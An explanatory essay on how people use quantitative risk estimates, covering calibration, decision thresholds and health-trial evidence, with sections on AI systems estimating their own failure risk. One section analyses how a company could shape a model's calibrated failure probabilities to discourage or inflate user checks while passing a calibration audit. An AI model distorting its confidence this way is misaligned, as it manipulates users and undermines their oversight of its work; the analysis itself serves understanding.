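# Whether people act on quantitative risk estimates, and how calibrated probabilities should be presented

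## Risk estimates, calibration and the steps from a number to an action

Risk communication is the practice of telling people how likely a harm is, and the field that studies what they do with that information. Weather services, intelligence agencies and climate scientists practise it, but much of the research on individuals comes from medicine, where calculators can estimate a patient's percentage risk from age, blood pressure and family history. Medical researchers have repeatedly found that some people understand their estimated risk but do not change their behaviour.

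*Improving cardiovascular disease risk communication in NHS Health Checks* (Hawking, Timmis and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 18 people about the NHS Health Check, the publicly funded screening for heart disease risk that England offers to adults aged 40 to 74. Most said they had changed something, usually something small such as walking more or eating less salt. A minority, who had attended out of duty, discounted scores that clashed with how healthy they felt and did not make the changes that staff advised. One of them had gone mainly to keep on good terms with the practice. A staff member told this patient that there was a 1 in 10 chance of a heart attack. In the interview the patient could still repeat the figure, but said that it "really doesn't seem right" and laughed at the idea of ever having a heart attack.

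### The four parts of a risk estimate

Health Checks use a calculator called QRISK2, which gives a percentage risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years (Riley, Coghill and colleagues, 2016, *Experiences of patients and healthcare professionals of NHS cardiovascular health checks*). The patient's version, "A 1 in 10 chance of a heart attack", leaves out the ten-year period and covers only one of the conditions that the calculator counts.

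A risk estimate has four parts: the harmful event, the reference class (the group of similar cases that supplies the probability), the time span, and the probability itself. If the speaker leaves one out, the listener fills it in. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, uses diabetes as an example. "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" includes all four parts. "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" omits the reference class and the time span, so a listener may take it to cover a whole lifetime. The two readings differ greatly, since a steady 10% a year comes to about 65% over ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

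Confusion about the reference class can go unnoticed for years. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, meaning that three to five of every ten patients who took it would have one. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), who report this case in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what the forecast in their title means. Meteorologists mean that when the weather is like today's, rain follows the next day in 3 cases out of 10. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that reading, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most common answer in those four cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time. The misreading made little difference to what people said they would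 do. On average, those with the standard reading said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area.

A treatment's effect on risk can be described in terms of absolute risk, which is the chance itself (say 18 in 100), or relative risk, which is the ratio of one chance to another. Polak and Green (2015), in *Using quantitative risk information in decisions about statins*, interviewed 34 people over 50 whose doctors had offered them statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. One of them, Barbara, recalled her doctor showing her that ten years on a statin would lower her risk of heart disease from 18% to 14%. That is an absolute reduction of 4 percentage points and a relative reduction of 22%. Both figures are correct, but someone who hears only "22% lower"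 cannot tell whether the risk started at 18% or at 0.18%.

### Which group does a person belong to?

Stating the reference class makes clear what a number means, but it does not settle which class was the right one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In its account of the problem, *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree* quotes the logician John Venn's observation that any individual thing has an indefinite number of attributes and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) gives the example of Sam, who wants to know his risk of dying in the next 12 months. Sam can look up the death rate among people of his age and sex who share his smoking habits. If he also matches on diet and exercise, the group changes, and so does the rate. If he keeps adding attributes, he is eventually the only person in the group,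 and there is no rate to look up. Dawid sees little evidence that the rate converges, as the group narrows, on some "deep" risk that is Sam's own.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much this matters for one patient. They estimated the probability of cancer for each of 100 women with an ovarian tumour, using 59,400 versions of a risk calculator. The versions differed in the ways that competent researchers' models differ: the statistical method, the handling of missing data, the definition of tumour size, the hospital that supplied the training cases, and which cases the sample happened to include. On average the versions performed very well across the group. But even when each version was trained on 10,000 synthetic cases, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points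 on average, and for one patient they spanned 99. A common cut-off for surgery in this field is 10%, and on average 11% of the versions put a patient on the other side of that line from the majority. More data barely reduced this figure, which was 12% with only 400 training cases.

Barreñada and colleagues still think such calculators are worth using, because a policy of following them can benefit a population even when the estimate for any one person is uncertain. That seems right, but this uncertainty also makes it reasonable for a patient to wonder whether the number is really about them.

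### Calibration and discrimination

Anyone with enough records can check a set of risk estimates against what happened, though nobody can check a single estimate against a person's true risk. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If estimates are well calibrated, about 20% of the events given a 20% probability happen. Discrimination is how well an estimator gives higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The usual measure of discrimination is the c-statistic, or AUC. It is calculated from every possible pair of one person who had the event and one who did not, and it is the share of pairs in which the person who had the event had the higher estimate, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

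Take 200 patients, half of them in a higher-risk group where 70 have the event and half in a lower-risk group where 10 do.

| Forecaster | Estimate for the higher-risk 100 (70 have the event) | Estimate for the lower-risk 100 (10 have the event) | Calibrated? | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far too low | 7% | 1% | No | 0.81 |
| Matches the group rates | 70% | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| Same figure for everyone | 40% | 40% | Yes | 0.50 |
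| Perfect foresight | 100% for the 70, 0% for the rest | 100% for the 10, 0% for the rest | Yes | 1.00 |

*A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* provides the percentages in the top row and the outcomes they fail to match. The forecaster in that row sorts patients exactly as well as the one below it but understates the risk tenfold in both groups. The forecaster who says 40% to everyone is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients have the event, but is no help to a patient who wants to know which group they are in.

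Ranking patients correctly by risk may be enough for drawing up a waiting list, but whether a treatment is worth having depends on how high the risk is. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Calibration*. In records of 2 million British patients, QRISK2 and a rival calculator, NICE Framingham, had almost the same c-statistic (0.771 and 0.776), but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a 20% risk, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Good calibration in one place or period often doesn't hold in another, because a calculator built where a disease is common tends to overestimate risk where it is rarer, and patients and treatments change over the years.

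### Probabilities for events that happen once

Three days after announcing the death of Osama bin Laden, President Obama told a television interviewer that the intelligence on bin Laden's whereabouts left "a 55/45 situation". Dawid includes the remark in a collection of puzzling probabilities. Bin Laden either was in the house or was not, and there was no series of similar raids from which to calculate a frequency.

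In *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (Scientific American, 2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter favours a definition in which a 70% forecast of rain means that rain should follow on about 70% of the occasions when the same forecaster says 70%. Calibration is then a property of the forecaster's record, and that record is the reason to take a single forecast seriously. The definition also works for facts that are already settled. Spiegelhalter flips a coin, looks at it and covers it up. An onlooker's probability of heads is still a half, although the only uncertainty left is the onlooker's ignorance. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of uncertainty "epistemic" and the randomness of future events "aleatory".

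Dawid shows that a forecaster can be calibrated but useless, for example by giving a 50% chance of rain every evening where it rains every other day. Checking subsets of days reveals the problem, because it always rains on the odd days and the forecaster still says 50%. In Dawid's strictest test, the checker can pick subsets using anything the forecaster knew at the time, such as Tuesdays that followed two wet days. Two forecasters who use the same information and pass every such test must, in the long run, give practically the same probabilities. But changing any finite number of their forecasts would not spoil the long-run record, so even this test cannot determine the correct probability for a particular day. Someone who hears a one-off probability can therefore ask for little beyond the record behind it.

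### From the number to the action

Even if the record is good, the person who receives the number still has to notice it, understand it, believe that it applies to them, weigh it against the drawbacks of acting, and act. Research on disaster warnings lists similar steps. Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, put reception, attention and comprehension before any decision. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) adds that people must believe the warning and see that it applies to them, which they do partly by checking with one another before they act.

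Many people don't get past the early steps between a risk estimate and an action. *Mammographic screening for young women with a family history of breast cancer* reports that 73% of the women in a screening programme said someone had told them their risk level, and 63% reported what it was. Of those who reported it, 69% were correct. So a little over four in ten of all the women correctly reported their risk level, though the clinics may never have told some of the others. People can also misunderstand a figure they know. Riley and colleagues interviewed a woman who found her QRISK2 score of 20.8% reassuring because she presumed it was low, although it counts as high.

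People can believe a risk estimate without applying it to themselves. Woof, McWilliams and colleagues (2023), in *How do women at increased risk of breast cancer make sense of their risk?*, interviewed eight women who had learned that their ten-year risk was above average or high. The estimate did little to change ideas the women had already formed, often from watching relatives and friends with the disease, and only three of the eight went to the consultation the screening study had encouraged them all to attend. The sample is very small, but in a much larger trial of diabetes risk estimates, *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk*, 93% of recipients thought their estimate fairly or very accurate, and the estimates had no effect on their physical activity.

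Barbara got as far as the comparison, where she understood her 4 percentage points but was not sure she wanted a drug for so small a difference. Others start to act and then stop. One patient in Hawking and colleagues' study, whose son had printed out diet plans, followed them for a few days and then put them in a drawer.

These steps help find where a number stopped having any effect, but they describe actual decisions only loosely. Lindell and Perry themselves say that few people go through every stage in order, and that a sufficiently credible source can get people to evacuate without explanation. Polak and Green found people acting on numbers they did not understand. Barbara, for example, made up her mind because of a cholesterol reading of "9 or something", but also said that you don't really know what such numbers mean.

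Studies also need to measure decisions and actions separately. A questionnaire can record an intention on the day a person receives the estimate, and many studies measure nothing further. Measuring behaviour takes months of follow-up, and even then researchers often rely on self-reports, as did all seven of the diet studies in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*. An effect on intentions is weak evidence of an effect on behaviour, and an early change in behaviour may not last.

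### Informing a choice and changing behaviour

Whether a risk estimate has failed if someone changes nothing depends on the communicator's aim. Trevena and colleagues write for people who want patients to make an informed choice. Hawking and colleagues wanted patients to live differently, so their printed risk report used messages about what other people do and figures for survival instead of death, to encourage cautious choices about medication. Doctors have reasons for both aims. Barrett, Ricco and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating statin evidence to support shared decision-making*, describe a balance between doing what is best for patients and letting them decide.

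The same conversation can succeed by one aim and fail by the other. If Barbara had turned down the statin because 4 points in ten years was not worth it to her, a doctor who set out to inform her would have succeeded, and one who set out to get her onto statins would have failed. Larry, another of Polak and Green's interviewees, was told by his doctor, who pointed a finger at him, that with the tablets he would live to be an old man, and that without them, who knows. Larry has always taken his tablets, so the doctor's persuasion worked, but it gave Larry no probability and included a promise that no doctor can keep.

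Mixing the aims of persuading and informing does harm when the audience mistakes advocacy for assessment. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British government wanted a document on Iraqi weapons to argue for its policy, while the intelligence committee that supplied the material meant to give a dispassionate assessment. Van der Bles and colleagues recount that the public version did not clearly convey the committee's warnings about the limits of the intelligence.

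Unchanged behaviour alone proves little about whether someone considered a risk estimate. The person may not have taken in the number, or may have weighed it and found it below their decision threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worthwhile for them.

### AI systems that estimate their own risk

The same questions now arise for large language models ("models" for short), AI systems trained to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A user or developer can ask a model for an own-risk estimate: the probability that its answer is wrong, that it will fail at a task, or that it will do harm. The most familiar case is a wrong answer. *How to measure metacognition* treats a person's confidence as the probability that a judgement they have just made is correct, and assesses it like a weather forecast. A model's stated confidence in its own answer (its verbalised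 confidence) can be checked in the same way. The answer, like the covered coin, is already settled, but "90% sure" still needs a reference class, because a model can be well calibrated on school chemistry and badly calibrated on tax law. An estimate of the chance of failing at a future task also needs a deadline and an agreed meaning of "failed". Estimates of harm are the hardest to check. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, and it would be unacceptable to let 200 serious harms happen to collect that data.

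## When a probability should change a decision

Suppose someone can pay an amount C for a precaution that fully prevents a loss L. If the loss has probability p, they lose p × L on average without the precaution. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L, which is the person's decision threshold.

Under what meteorologists call the cost-loss rule, people should act when the probability of a loss exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather forecaster, traces the rule to papers from 1952 and 1977 and notes that this ratio is enough to describe a particular user's decision problem. A council that can prevent £20,000 of accidents by spending £1,000 to grit a road has a threshold of 5%, as does a gardener who can protect a £10 plant for 50p. At a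 10% chance of frost, both should act, but someone with a 15% threshold should not.

Many precautions prevent only part of the loss. If a precaution removes a share e of it, the average saving is p × e × L, and the precaution is worth taking when that is more than C. For Barbara, the patient who was unsure about a statin, p was 18% and e was 22%, which multiply to the 4-percentage-point reduction in risk she hesitated over. By this rule she should take the tablets if ten years of them seem to her less than 4% as bad as getting heart disease.

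Sometimes a precaution leads to a loss only when the harm doesn't occur. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives an example in which the loss is 1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day, 3 for getting wet, and 0 for carrying an umbrella in the rain. The average loss is then 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying it is better when the chance of rain is above 25%. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) has a formula that covers all of these cases, under which a person should act when p > C/(L + C − M), where M is their total loss if they take the precaution and the event happens anyway. Setting M to 0 gives the umbrella rule, and setting it to C + (1 − e)L gives the statin rule.

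Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people how likely rain had to be before they would take an umbrella, and the average answer was about 55%. On Höltgen's way of counting, this would mean that getting wet bothers them slightly less than carrying an umbrella they don't need. That is hard to believe, and they probably weren't working out a threshold.

### When unchanged behaviour is the right response

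If a precaution costs 1 and the possible loss is 100, the threshold for taking it is 1%. Suppose someone in this position learns that their risk is 6%, not 3% as they had thought. The average saving from the precaution doubles from 3 to 6, but they should take it at either level of risk. Someone with a threshold of 10% should not take it in either case. The new estimate should change decisions only for people whose thresholds lie between 3% and 6%.

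*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a related result for an AI agent deciding whether to act on stored information that may be false, when it can first spend resources on a check. The check is a waste if no outcome would change what the agent does. The same is true for a person considering paying for a risk test, at least if they would use the answer only to decide about one precaution.

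Unchanged behaviour is better evidence that people ignored a number when the trial is large, because their thresholds for acting presumably vary and some should fall between the old estimate and the new one. It is also better evidence when the precaution comes in degrees. Unlike having an operation, walking can be increased by ten minutes a day or by forty, and a doubled risk would usually justify at least a little more. To tell whether someone used a number, a researcher would need to know roughly what that person's threshold was, and could ask what probability would have led them to act differently.

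### What calibration guarantees

The cost-loss rule uses the probability of harm, but a person has only a forecaster's stated number. If the forecaster is calibrated, the person can use that number as the probability. Harm happens on about 6% of the occasions when a calibrated forecaster says 6%. Over those occasions, taking the precaution costs C each time and skipping it costs an average of about 6% of L, so comparing 6% with C/L picks the option with the lower average cost. The same is true for 20% or any other stated number. Whatever C and L are, comparing the stated number with C/L therefore does best on average among all rules that turn that number into an action.

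*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this result, which holds for any set of actions and preferences. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) divides it into "no surprises" and "no regrets". "No surprises" means that users' average losses match what the forecasts led them to expect. "No regrets" has a technical meaning, which is that no other rule for turning the same numbers into actions would have lowered their average loss. Conversely, only a calibrated forecaster leaves every possible user without regret. If a forecaster says 10% and the harm follows 20% of the time, anyone whose threshold is between 10% and 20% skips a precaution that was worth taking.

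One practical benefit of calibration is that the forecaster doesn't need to know the users' costs, and the users don't need to know how the forecaster works. Foster and Hart's *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) describes a large online retailer that replaced an old forecasting model with a neural network that was much more accurate and also calibrated. The retailer lost money until the team that used the forecasts to make decisions adjusted to the change. Presumably the team had learned to correct for the old model's errors and kept making the same corrections to the new model's forecasts.

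Slight miscalibration does limited damage. If a stated probability differs from the actual frequency by an amount d, the user chooses wrongly only when their threshold for acting lies between the two. The mistake then raises their expected loss by at most d × L per occasion, where L is the potential loss. For an error of 2 percentage points and a potential loss of 100, the increase is at most 2.

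Full calibration is much harder to achieve when there are many possible outcomes. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, imagine clinics that buy predictions about skin lesions, with a probability for each of several diseases. The number of possible combinations of probabilities grows so fast with the number of diseases that nobody could collect enough patients to check them all. The paper proposes a weaker standard, decision calibration, which ignores errors that could not affect any decision the users face. Users who act on decision-calibrated predictions can still work out their average losses in advance, and none would do better by choosing as if they had another user's losses.

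With one precaution and one harm, decision calibration means that the predictions are right on average both over the cases where the user acts and over the cases where the user doesn't. Suppose a user checks an AI model's work whenever the predicted chance of failure is above 10%. The predicted chance is 4% for half of the tasks and 8% for the other half, but the actual failure rates are 0% and 12%. The user checks nothing, and across all the tasks the average prediction and the failure rate are both 6%. The predictions are therefore decision-calibrated for this user, though they aren't calibrated. The user would have done better to check the 8% tasks but had no way of knowing that. Kiyani and colleagues prove that someone who knows only that the predictions are decision-calibrated for them, and who wants the best result in the worst case consistent with that, should still act as if the predictions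 were the true probabilities.

*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) describes a system that public schools in Wisconsin use to predict each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. The authorities decide what help to offer based on whether a pupil is classed as high, medium or low risk. The predicted percentages are not calibrated, either one by one or on average within each category. Pupils in the high-risk category do graduate less often than the others, which may be enough for deciding whom to help first but not for estimating how many will drop out.

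These guarantees are all about averages, and Zhao and colleagues warn against reading them as promises about individual decisions. The guarantees also cover only comparisons between the threshold rule and other rules that use nothing but the stated number. A user with other information, including their own confidence that an answer is wrong, may do better. Höltgen points out that the stakes must also be equal from case to case, or the forecasts must be calibrated separately for each level of stakes. Suppose a model assigns a 5% chance of failure to each of 1,000 tasks, and 50 of them fail. If the user loses 2 for each failure on half of the tasks and 18 for each failure on the other half, the expected loss is 500. If all the failures are in the half with the larger losses, the user loses 900.

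### Two calibrated models and 1,000 tasks

Calibrated probabilities can also differ in how useful they are. Suppose an AI agent does 1,000 tasks and fails at 50 of them. A check costs $1 and always catches a failure, and an uncaught failure costs $10, so the user's threshold for checking a task is a 10% chance of failure.

| Stated chance of failure | Calibrated? | Tasks checked | Uncaught failures | Total cost |
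|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | Yes | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| 1% on 800 tasks (8 fail), 21% on 200 (42 fail) | Yes | 200 | 8 | 280 |
| 0.2% on the same 800, 4.2% on the same 200 | No | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| 100% on the 50 that fail, 0% on the rest | Yes | 50 | 0 | 50 |

If a calibrated model gives every task a 5% chance of failure, the user checks nothing and the failures cost 500. A second calibrated model gives each task either a 1% or a 21% chance, so the user checks the 200 tasks rated 21%, where most of the failures are, and the cost falls to 280. The c-statistic is 0.50 for the first model and 0.84 for the second. Weather forecasters measure this kind of gain as relative economic value, the saving as a share of what perfect foresight would save. Here it is 220 out of 450, or 49%.

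The model that gives 0.2% or 4.2% sorts the tasks just as well, but its user never checks and has a regret of 220, which is how much they would have saved had they known that 4.2% really meant 21%.

Better sorting, with estimates of 1% or 21% instead of always 5%, helps only users whose thresholds are between 1% and 21%. If an uncaught failure costs 4, the threshold is 25%, so users check nothing with either calibrated model. If it costs 200, the threshold is 0.5%, and they check everything.

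Perdomo and Recht's *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) argues that, apart from giving everyone a shared reading of the numbers, "calibration doesn't mean much", since calibrated forecasts can be useless for decisions. Höltgen replies that if two forecasters sort cases equally well, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. Both points hold in this example, where always forecasting 5% is calibrated but nearly useless, and correcting forecasts of 0.2% and 4.2% to 1% and 21% saves 220 without changing how the cases are sorted.

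### Calibrated numbers from an interested sender

Suppose the company selling the agent would rather its customers didn't check, perhaps because checking makes the product look slow. The company knows which 200 tasks are risky. If its model gives those tasks a 21% chance of failure and the rest 1%, the customer checks the 200. If the model gives every task 5% instead, the customer checks none and ends up 220 worse off, yet an auditor who compares the stated probabilities with the failure rate finds nothing wrong.

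A company that charged for checks would want the opposite, and it could also achieve this while staying calibrated. It could add 244 randomly chosen safe tasks to the 200 risky ones and state 10% for all 444, of which about 44 fail. It would still state 1% for the other 556. A customer who checks at 10% then buys 444 checks and misses five or six failures, for a total cost of about 500, the same as with no information. The company has then taken away the whole benefit of the information, but while it stays calibrated it can't make the customer worse off than that, at least on average. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) notes that this limit exists in the standard theory of persuasion because the receiver could always ignore the message.

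*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows how much a forecaster can distort forecasts and still pass a calibration test. In the long run, the forecaster can merge higher and lower honest forecasts into their average in any combination, but can't distort them in any other way. In one example, each day has an 80% chance of the same weather as the day before. Over ten days, a forecaster who honestly says 80% or 20% passes the paper's test, as does one who blurs this to 60% or 40%, but one who exaggerates to 100% or 0% fails. The paper also describes a financial platform whose precise forecasts improve its reputation but reduce the time users spend on the site, so vaguer forecasts can be its best choice.

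Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, so any audit has to tolerate some error. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) examines how a sender can use that tolerance to influence a receiver's decisions. It assumes that the sender knows the true probability in each case, while the receiver sees only the stated number and acts as if it were exact. The sender's average calibration error must stay within a fixed budget. If the sender's payoff depends only on how the receiver acts, the sender does best by overstating high probabilities, understating low ones, and being exactly calibrated in the middle.

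A small tolerance for calibration error can matter a lot near a threshold. If an uncaught failure in the 1,000-task example costs 25, the threshold is 4%, and a customer given the accurate estimate of 5% checks everything, at a cost of 1,000. If the model instead gives 3.9% for every task, it is off by only 1.1 percentage points, but the customer checks nothing and loses 1,250. Feng and Tang find, however, that a larger tolerance doesn't always hurt the receiver. In one of their examples, the receiver does better than with perfect calibration because the sender's best strategy also changes.

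*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) drops the strong assumption that the sender knows the true probabilities. The sender instead learns from past data and makes predictions for one or more receivers, which must be decision-calibrated for each of them. No receiver could then have gained much by consistently swapping one action for another. The sender's algorithm comes close to the best result that decision calibration allows. With a single receiver, it does about as well as a sender who knew the full distribution and had the same predictors to choose from. This setting is closer to that of an AI company, which has records of past failures but doesn't know the true probabilities. The sender's aims can also be benign, as when an electricity supplier publishes forecasts of strain on the grid so that people will use less power.

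A suspicious customer could ask for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). Lower scores are better. *Calibeating* (2022) explains that the score is the sum of a calibration part and a part that reflects how well the forecasts separate the cases. In the 1,000-task example, the model that always gives 5% scores 0.0475, and the one that gives 1% or 21% scores 0.0411. But a customer who saw only the 0.0475 wouldn't know that 0.0411 was possible. The customer would learn more by comparing failure rates across types of task, if they can tell which types are likely to be risky.

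### Where the rule stops helping

The rule needs a figure for L, and users of AI agents often don't have one. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a user should confirm an agent's steps, counting only the time involved. Its discussion lists losses that are harder to quantify, such as an email to the wrong person or a permanently deleted file. If a failure might be anywhere from 5 to 100 times as bad as the trouble of checking, the threshold could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, and an estimate of 5% doesn't settle whether to check. It can help to start from the probability instead. At 5%, a check is worthwhile if a failure would be more than 20 times as bad as the trouble of checking, which people may find easier to judge.

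The rule also minimises average losses, which not everyone wants to do. Someone who would be ruined by a loss can count it at more than its money value, which lowers their threshold. Other kinds of caution don't fit the rule. Höltgen notes that a person who cares only about the worst outcome should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above zero. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, considers someone who wants the best result they can be, say, 95% sure of getting. If a single precaution is available and costs less than the loss, this person takes it when the probability of the loss is above 5% and not otherwise, however large the loss is. They would take no precaution against a 4% chance of losing everything.

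The person who takes the precaution may not be the one who suffers the loss. If only 2 of the 10 lost in each failure fall on the user, the user's own threshold for checking is 50%. They won't check even the tasks with a 21% chance of failure, so the better model doesn't help the people who bear the other 8. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when the consequences of missing a defect in AI-written code feel remote, a shallow review is rational even for someone who means to be careful. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the problem will grow, because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. Making the user liable for the whole loss would solve this problem, but giving them a better probability doesn't.

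The rule is least reliable for very small probabilities of very large losses, which people also have trouble grasping. If the harm would be a million times as great as the burden of a check, the threshold is one in a million. Nobody can test calibration at that level, because at that rate it would take about 200 million tasks to observe 200 harms. The stated number also matters less than the chance that the method behind it is wrong. Suppose a method puts the risk at 1 in 100 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the method is badly mistaken and the risk is 1 in 100. The overall probability is then at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the threshold. But the 1 in 1,000 is itself a guess, and with a large enough loss almost any guess would justify almost any precaution. It may be more sensible to require a check every time for such actions, regardless of the estimate, and *When Should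 Users Check?* suggests exploring mandatory checkpoints like this.

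## Whether personal risk numbers change health behaviour

Researchers can test whether a risk estimate changes behaviour by randomly choosing who receives one and comparing what the two groups do afterwards. They have done this mainly in health, using estimates from genetic tests, risk calculators and scans.

### Genetic risk estimates

*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, a 2016 review of 18 trials, does not support the prediction that genetic tests would be especially motivating or the prediction that they would make people give up. Some researchers had expected more motivation because people might take a result from their own DNA more personally than a cholesterol reading. Others had feared that people would give up because they tend to see inherited diseases as hard to control. The trials gave people a genetic estimate of their risk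 of a disease such as lung cancer, diabetes or heart disease. Most comparison groups got no estimate, but in six trials they got one based on other information, such as family history or cholesterol.

| Behaviour | Trials (people) | Effect of the genetic estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 6 (2,663) | Odds ratio 0.92 | 0.63 to 1.35 |
| Healthier diet | 7 (1,784) | 0.12 standard deviations | −0.00 to 0.24 |
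| More physical activity | 6 (1,704) | −0.03 standard deviations | −0.13 to 0.08 |
| Attending screening or a support programme | 2 (891) | −0.04 standard deviations | −0.20 to 0.11 |

An odds ratio of 1 or a difference of 0 standard deviations would mean no effect, and the confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. None of the four results is statistically significant. If 10 in every 100 smokers would have quit anyway, the smoking result is compatible with as few as 6 or 7 or as many as 13 quitting after a genetic estimate. The diet result comes closest to an effect, and would mean that the average person with an estimate ate better than about 55% of those without one. But the diet results are self-reported, and people who have just been warned may describe their meals more favourably.

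The reviewers judged only four of the 18 trials to have a low risk of bias. In ten, the genetic result was not the only difference between the groups. In one smoking trial, for example, the people who received a result also had telephone counselling, which probably made the result look more effective than it was.

Many of these trials tested a single gene. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. A 2025 review, *Effects of polygenic risk score communication on health outcomes*, covers 27 trials of such scores, most of them for cancer, heart disease or diabetes. Twenty-two outcomes were measured in at least two trials, and none showed a significant effect. The difference in physical activity was 0.01 standard deviations.

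People who received their polygenic scores were 1.5 times as likely to use statins, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.29. If 10 in 100 people would otherwise take a statin, this interval corresponds to between 10 and 23 taking one after receiving their scores. The trials are therefore compatible with no change in statin use or with a doubling, which would be an important effect. One nearly significant result among 22 outcomes is weak evidence, but the clearest effect in the large Swedish trial described below was also on statin use.

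The abstracts of the polygenic trials are more positive than the pooled results. Of 26 abstracts, 15 made favourable claims about the scores, but only five of those 15 were supported by any statistically significant result. Another 69 outcomes appeared in one trial each, and five of them were significant. Chance alone would produce three or four, so an isolated positive result is hard to interpret. *Consumer Health Informatics to Advance Precision Prevention* describes a trial of 948 people, some of whom received a genetic estimate of their melanoma risk. A year later, those who received it had no less exposure to ultraviolet light but 28% less sunburn. They may have covered up better on the sunniest days, or the difference may have been due to chance.

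### Calculator scores and cancer screening

Risk calculators have not reliably changed daily habits. *Can Communicating Personalised Disease Risk Promote Healthy Behaviour Change?* (French, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) compared nine systematic reviews covering 36 studies of smoking, diet, physical activity and drinking. None of the reviews concluded that personalised risk information had strong or consistent effects, and numerical estimates were the least promising kind. One review, which covered three randomised trials of heart risk scores, found no effect on any of the four behaviours, but it did find small, consistent reductions in cholesterol and blood pressure. This may be because the scores influenced doctors' prescriptions more than patients' habits.

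Usher-Smith, Silarova and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of interventions incorporating personalised cancer risk information on intentions and behaviour*, found 12 trials that measured screening attendance after people received an estimate of their cancer risk. Attendance was the same with and without the estimate (relative risk 1.00, interval 0.97 to 1.03), even though going to an appointment takes less effort than changing a diet and so ought to be easier to influence.

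An earlier review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found a small increase in the uptake of screening tests. In *Personalised risk communication for informed decision making about taking screening tests*, the odds of taking up a test were 1.15 times as high among people who received a risk score or category (interval 1.02 to 1.29). If 50 in 100 people would have taken the test anyway, this raises the number to 53 or 54. Cochrane rates the evidence as low quality, and the review's search for trials ended in 2012. The review also includes trials of people already known to be at high risk, whom Usher-Smith and colleagues left out.

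ACP Gastroenterology's *CRC screening completion not improved by personalizing risk info* (2025) describes a more recent trial in 41 primary care clinics in the American Midwest. The trial tested messages to patients and clinicians about each patient's risk of advanced growths in the bowel. After six months, the personal messages had made no apparent difference to how many patients completed screening.

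If the aim is to inform people, though, attendance is a poor measure of success, because accurate estimates should lead some of them to have less screening. One trial in Usher-Smith and colleagues' review included women having cervical smears at British clinics, all of them at low or very low risk. Those who discussed their risk with a member of staff for ten minutes had about half the odds of wanting the next test within a year, compared with the other women. In an American study, women aged 35 to 49 with a ten-year breast cancer risk below 1.5% became more willing to wait until 50 for a mammogram, while women at higher risk kept to their plans. Cochrane describes the evidence on informed choice as strong, although it comes from only three trials. In these, 45% of people who received a personal estimate made an informed choice about screening, compared with 20% of those who received general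 information.

### Remembering the number without believing it

Most people remember their risk estimate, at least for a while. Bayne, Fairey and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, found that 87% of people could repeat their estimated cancer risk exactly, straight after receiving it, but only 44% gave a matching figure when asked what they thought their own risk was. Among about 100 women in a breast cancer study who remembered their estimate correctly, only 17% believed it to within half a percentage point, while 71% thought their risk was higher and 12% thought it was lower.

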